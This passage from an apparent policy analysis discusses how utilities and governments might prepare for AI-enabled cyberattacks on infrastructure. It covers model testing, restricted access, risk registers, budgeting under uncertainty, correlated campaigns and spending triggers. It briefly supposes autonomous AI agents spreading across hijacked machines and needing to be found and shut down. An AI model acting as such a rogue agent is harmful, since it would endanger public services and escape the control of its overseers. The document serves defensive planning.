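The HACCA report cites the Morris worm, a self-copying program that infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day in 1988. The US government funded the first centre for coordinating responses to major computer incidents only after the worm had spread, though it did so within days. The report recommends that governments and industry set up ways now to share information about autonomous attacks, particularly reports of agents behaving strangely. It also recommends targeted support for important but poorly funded organisations such as utilities and healthcare providers.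 Some may need shared security services because they have no staff free to act on advice.

### Safeguards at the level of the AI model

The HACCA researchers divide defence into delaying the spread of dangerous agents, defending targets, detecting attacks and disrupting them. A utility can do a lot to defend itself and something to detect attacks. The rest is mostly up to governments, AI developers and companies that rent out computing power. They can, for example, protect models from theft or check who is renting large numbers of AI chips. Checking customers won't stop an agent that runs on hijacked machines, as the experimental worm did.

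Testing a model before release can give warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. UK ministers used AISI's results on Mythos this way in the government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, sent a week after Anthropic announced the model. A test helps protect a waterworks only if the developer adds safeguards or restricts access in response, or if operators use the warning to prepare.

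A developer can restrict its most capable model to approved users, ideally including the people who maintain widely used software, so that they can find and fix flaws before most attackers have an equally good tool. The HACCA report calls this differential access. The head start is temporary because other developers are building similar models. RUSI's commentary on Mythos argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still make a difference, including physical systems and insiders. This gives the utility another reason to guard its drawings and check who has access to the plant.

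Developers can also leave attack material out of a model's training data. This may remove only part of its hacking ability, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which a useful model needs.

Even a partial reduction in capability could matter in a long attack. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each stage of a ten-stage attack, and leaving the material out lowers this to 80%. With no retries, the full attack would succeed 11% of the time instead of 35%. But if the developer's previous model passed each stage only a third of the time, it would almost never have completed the attack, so the new model would still be far more dangerous.

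Open-weight models limit how well all these safeguards work. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the missing material back into a published model, and the developer can't withdraw that model. Restrictions on the best closed models help only until an open-weight model catches up. KBY reports that AISI's work suggests a gap of four to six months, and the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to the Astra models' during 2027.

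In four to six months, the utility could still change its passwords, take systems off the internet and practise cutting the link to the control network. But at four a month, it could replace only 16 to 24 of its 200 old controllers.

### Where the plans compete

The NCSC wants urgent investment in resilience, but even with more money, a utility can't immediately hire another engineer who knows the plant. Suppose it has one, who works 200 days a year and needs two days to test each fix. Testing two fixes a month takes 48 days a year, while testing six takes 144 and leaves 56 for maintenance, training and exercises. Faster patching therefore leaves less time to prepare for an intruder who gets in anyway. Taking systems off the internet relieves some of this pressure, because their fixes can more often wait until planned maintenance.

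The plans can also conflict over network connections, which automatic updates and outside monitoring need but isolation removes. A one-way link, which lets readings out of the plant but no commands in, satisfies part of both plans. Someone still has to carry updates in by hand, which makes patching slower.

| Supported by | Measure | Conflict over money or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Both framings | Take systems off the internet | Engineers and suppliers lose remote access and make more site visits |
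| Both framings | Patch internet-facing systems within hours | Needs staff on call at night and at weekends |
| Both framings | Tighten accounts and program credentials | Modest cost, but old controllers need separate protection |
| Both framings | Contain intrusions in the office network automatically | Staff have to deal with false alarms |
| Both framings | Replace old controllers, starting with those on paths to critical systems | High cost, and the work needs the same engineers and shutdowns as exercises |
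| Both framings | Test AI models and restrict access to the most capable | Developers pay, and some legitimate defenders lose access |
| Mainly the multiplier framing | Clear the backlog of minor flaws that lead nowhere critical | Uses time that staff could spend practising isolation |
| Mainly the discontinuity framing | Prepare to run the plant by hand for weeks | Needs more crews than an automated plant employs |
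| Mainly the discontinuity framing | Rehearse simultaneous attacks on many utilities | Takes crews and managers off normal work, and no single utility has much reason to pay |
| Mainly the discontinuity framing | Prepare to find and shut down computers running a rogue agent | Governments have to pay for specialists they may never need |

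## Deciding how far to prepare under uncertainty

The two managers might agree about the future and still write different plans. Suppose both think there is an 80% chance that next year's attacks will be faster versions of this year's, and a 20% chance that an AI agent will get into dozens of utilities at once. One manager plans for the faster attacks because they are likelier, while the other plans for the AI agent because it would do far more damage. The first is thinking like a threat assessor, who usually asks what is most likely to happen, and the second like an emergency planner, who asks how bad an event they should be able to cope with.

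### The most likely outcome and the reasonable worst case

The NCSC judged that ransomware "almost certainly represents the most likely disruptive threat" to Britain's civil nuclear industry, The Record reported. Operators can learn from this what kind of attack to expect, but not how many days they should be able to manage without their computers.

For that, British planners use a reasonable worst case, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The register is the public version of a classified assessment, and officials build each scenario in stages:

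1. A department takes charge of the risk and writes the scenario. The Royal Geographical Society's *Reinsurance approaches to inform the National Security Risk Assessment methodology review* counts more than 100 such risk owners.
2. Panels of specialists challenge it. Government evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists a Cyber Expert Group among them.
3. Once officials have agreed the scenario, the department scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. For malicious risks, likelihood means the chance of the event within two years, because such threats change quickly. For other risks the period is five years.
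4. Departments and local emergency planners use the results to write response plans and build up what they need to carry them out, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*.

The 2026 register adds a cyberattack scenario in which an attacker gets into one water company's operational technology and releases destructive malware, leaving the company unable to see or control its systems. Recovery could take several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government gives the scenario a 5–25% chance and rates its impact "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

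The NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely", which meant a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. On the risk register's scale, anything above 25% gets the highest score for likelihood. The comparison is loose, because the NCSC was judging whether anyone would develop such attacks, and the chance that one hits a British water company must be lower. Still, governments may need to prepare for such attacks, as the think tanks argue, even if the NCSC is right that they are unlikely.

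This doesn't settle the whole dispute, because assessors still have to decide which extremes are too unlikely to include. An assessor who gives a mass attack by autonomous agents a 5% chance will include it, while one who thinks it practically impossible will leave it out. British assessors have chosen too narrowly before. According to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024), the Covid-19 Inquiry found that they had relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, complained that the 2023 register's pandemic figures still looked anchored to influenza and that AI was missing from its acute risks, meaning sudden emergencies.

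In 2026 the UK government still classes AI as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually over years. It requires departments to show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse, but its guide describes AI's effect on cyberattacks only as a multiplier, making them faster, more efficient and easier to launch.

Planners can avoid some of the argument by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, as the British government does. A town without water needs tankers whether the cause is a burst main, a criminal or an AI agent. But after an attack, repairs may not last, because an attacker who is still in the network can undo them. There may also be too few tankers. The government warns that its standard response could be overwhelmed if an outage affected hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted for weeks, and that it might have to consider evacuating people.

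### How much a disputed probability can justify

Planners can't set a budget from a worst case alone. They also need its probability, which they can multiply by the loss it would cause to get the expected loss. Suppose a major attack on infrastructure has a 5% chance of happening over the life of a protection programme and would cost the country £10 billion. The expected loss is £500 million. If the programme would cut that by 40%, it is worth up to £200 million.

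| Chance of the attack | Expected loss | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £10 million | £4 million |
| 1% | £100 million | £40 million |
| 5% | £500 million | £200 million |
| 20% | £2 billion | £800 million |

The justified budget is proportional to the probability, which is the number people disagree about most. An official who puts the chance at 1% and a researcher who puts it at 20% will reach budgets that differ by a factor of 20, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. Even the register's official range of 5–25% for the water attack allows a fivefold difference. If that attack cost £500 million, the same 40% reduction would be worth between £10 million and £50 million.

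The other inputs are uncertain too. The UK government's *Economic impact of a systemic cyber incident rail sector scenario*, which estimates the cost of a worst-case cyberattack on the railways, describes the scenario as hypothetical and the results as "indicative only". The 40% is even harder to estimate, because a programme that works well against human intruders may be much less effective against a faster AI agent.

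The test is also easy to abuse. Someone could claim a 0.1% chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe, which has an expected loss of £1 billion, twice that of the original example. Nobody can show that the chance is 0.1% rather than 0.001%, so the budget goes to whoever imagines the largest disaster. Excluding highly unlikely extremes prevents this, but it risks excluding a real threat.

It is more useful to calculate how likely the attack would have to be for the programme to pay for itself. If the programme costs £20 million, the break-even probability is 0.5%, so the official and the researcher should both approve it. If it costs £600 million, the break-even probability is 15%, and only the researcher should approve it. They then have to argue only about measures whose break-even probability falls between their estimates. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments regularly publish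 the costs of accepting a major risk alongside the costs of acting on it, and break-even probabilities would be a natural addition.

### Attacks that arrive together

The expected loss can also hide how attacks are spread over time. In a country with 100 water utilities, each with a 2% chance of suffering a disruptive attack in any month, attackers would disrupt two a month on average. If the attacks were independent, attackers would disrupt ten or more utilities in the same month only about once in 2,400 years.

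Now suppose all the risk comes from one campaign, which has a 2% chance of succeeding in any month and disrupts all 100 utilities when it does. On average, two utilities are still disrupted each month, but ten or more are now disrupted at once every 50 months, or about every four years.

In a typical month of independent attacks, the 98 utilities that weren't hit can lend crews to the two that were, but in the campaign no utility has a crew to spare. If neighbours' help would cut an outage from 20 days to five, the independent attacks cause an average of ten days of lost service a month across the country, and the campaign causes an average of 40 days a month.

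The real risk is probably a mixture. The middle row of the table assumes a 1.9% chance of an independent attack on each utility and a 0.1% chance of a campaign against all of them.

| Source of the risk | Average disrupted per month | Ten or more in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attacks only | 2 | Once in 29,000 months |
| 95% independent attacks, 5% shared campaign | 2 | About once in 1,000 months |
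| Shared campaign only | 2 | Once in 50 months |

Moving only a twentieth of the risk into a shared campaign makes a mass failure about 30 times as frequent. A planner can therefore have reason to prepare for a coordinated attack without believing that most attacks will be coordinated. An individual utility can't see the difference in its own figures, because its monthly risk is about 2% in every row. Only a regulator or government that looks at all 100 utilities together has a reason to pay for the extra crews.

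Opinions differ on how likely such a campaign is. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) points out that American water systems are mostly not connected to each other, so an attack on one would affect only its own community. An attack on electricity transmission could affect several states. The separation between water systems limits how far a failure can spread, but attackers can hit many systems. The same paper says that attacks on water systems in at least seven states were reported that July.

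Coordinated attacks also hit a Polish heat and power plant and renewable generators just after Christmas 2025, according to TechRound. RUSI reports that Britain's NCSC believed states were linked to around 75% of the infrastructure incidents it managed in the year to May 2026. A state can choose to attack many operators in the same week, for example at the start of a war. An AI agent that can run many intrusions at once would make such a campaign easier.

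Infosecurity Magazine describes the register's water scenario as involving a single company. Officials could add a version involving many companies, because mutual aid would fail in that case and they would need a different plan. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* reports that the register now includes variations on a worst case when those variations would require different plans.

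### The costs of preparing too much or too little

A utility that prepares too much for autonomous agents may neglect simpler work. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements on risk assessments and emergency plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's inspector general examined 1,062 large systems and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them, which together served about 26.6 million people. A utility with such vulnerabilities or violations would gain little from decoys designed to catch an advanced agent.

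Warnings also lose their effect if nothing seems to follow them. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within weeks of Horne's November warning, but the rise could easily have taken longer to appear. Suppose an agency warns every year of an attack that has a 20% chance of happening that year. There is about a 41% chance that four years will pass without one. By then many company boards will have stopped listening, even though the agency's estimate was correct.

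Preparing too little does the most harm where the work takes years. Britain's energy department, DESNZ, published its *Energy sector cyber security strategy* (2026) in May. The department plans an industry-wide exercise by the end of 2026, a 2027 pilot of better ways to detect hostile activity, and full deployment in 2028, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK unveils cyber strategy to protect energy infrastructure as threats intensify* (2026). If officials had waited for the NCSC to report a rise in AI-assisted attacks, they would have started six months later.

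The cost of acting too early depends on whether the utility would have needed the measure anyway. If it will eventually have to replace 200 old controllers for £20 million, doing so two years early costs only the interest, about £1.6 million at 4% a year, plus the risk of missing a better model. But if it pays 18 extra crews to stand by for manual operation and no attack comes, it loses almost the whole wage bill. It therefore makes sense to bring forward the controller replacement on fairly weak evidence and to require stronger evidence before hiring the crews.

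A utility can also pay for a project's preparation without committing itself to the rest. For a small part of the £20 million, engineers could survey the controllers, draw up the new designs and agree prices with a supplier. If the threat grows, the utility can then start work at once instead of spending a year on preparation.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an event that planners agree beforehand will release money or start work. GuidePoint Security's *BOD 26-04* describes a US government rule of this kind for repairing software flaws. Four facts determine the deadline for each repair: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them partial or total control. Once staff have established these facts, they don't have to debate the deadline.

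Planners could do the same with spending on AI threats. These triggers are only examples:

| Trigger | What would still be uncertain | What it could release |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes an undefended cyber range | Whether defenders would have stopped it | Overtime for faster patching, and a rehearsal of running the plant in isolation |
| A model gets into a defended range from outside and completes it | Whether attackers can obtain such a model | Automatic containment in the office network |
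| An open-weight model does the same | Whether anyone will use it against utilities | Monitoring at night and at weekends |
| Investigators confirm that an agent disrupted a utility's OT | Whether the same method would work elsewhere | Extra crews and shared recovery contracts |

Results from undefended cyber ranges are available early but provide weaker evidence, so planners should use them to trigger only cheap, quick measures. A confirmed AI-enabled attack on operational technology (OT) would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late for the first victims. Confirmation may also never come, because investigators often can't establish whether attackers used AI. Planners could instead define the trigger by its effect, such as three utilities losing control of their pumps in one month through the same weakness, regardless of who or what caused it.

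A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to carry out the measure. Open-weight models catch up with a range result within a few months, which is enough time to rehearse isolation but not to replace 200 controllers, so the utility shouldn't wait for a trigger to start replacing them.

Planners also have to define success precisely. Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range in three of ten attempts, and people could argue for months about whether that counts. Running more attempts reduces false alarms. If the trigger is success in at least half of all attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would reach it by luck about 15% of the time with ten attempts, but only 5% with 20.

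After any result, someone will find a reason why it shouldn't count. The reason may be good, as it was when critics pointed out that nobody was defending Zero Energy. If planners write the trigger down beforehand, people who make such arguments have to admit that they are changing the rule. Planners should also agree on what would make them spend less. For example, if capable open-weight models have been available for two years and attacks on OT haven't increased, the money for standby crews could go back to maintenance.

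### How often to review the assumptions

American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must review their risk assessments and emergency plans every five years. According to the EPA, the deadlines for those serving up to 99,999 people fall in 2026, so a utility that certifies its plan this year doesn't have to do so again until 2031.

AISI's assumptions have not lasted nearly that long. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Over five years, the first rate would multiply task length by about 180 and the second by about 7,000. Neither figure is a sensible forecast for 2031, but three months of new evidence raised the projection nearly fortyfold.

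British reviews are somewhat more frequent. The government has updated its classified risk assessment about every two years, and the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a thorough review of the national emergency strategy at least every three years. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported the Five Eyes agencies' view that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months. If they are right, these intervals are too long for AI, though reasonable for floods.

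Rewriting every plan every few months would be a poor solution. If a rewrite took the utility's only engineer 20 days, doing it quarterly would use 80 of her 200 working days a year. Assumptions about attackers, such as how fast they exploit new flaws and which AI models they can run, go out of date quickly, but valves, storage tanks and the number of crews a pumping station needs change slowly.

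A national agency could check the assumptions about attackers once a quarter on behalf of every utility and publish a page listing which triggers had been met. It could re-score the worst-case scenarios once a year, with people from outside government challenging the scores, as the Inquiry recommended for emergency planning generally. The engineer would read one page every three months and reopen her plan between full reviews only if something on that page affected her plant.
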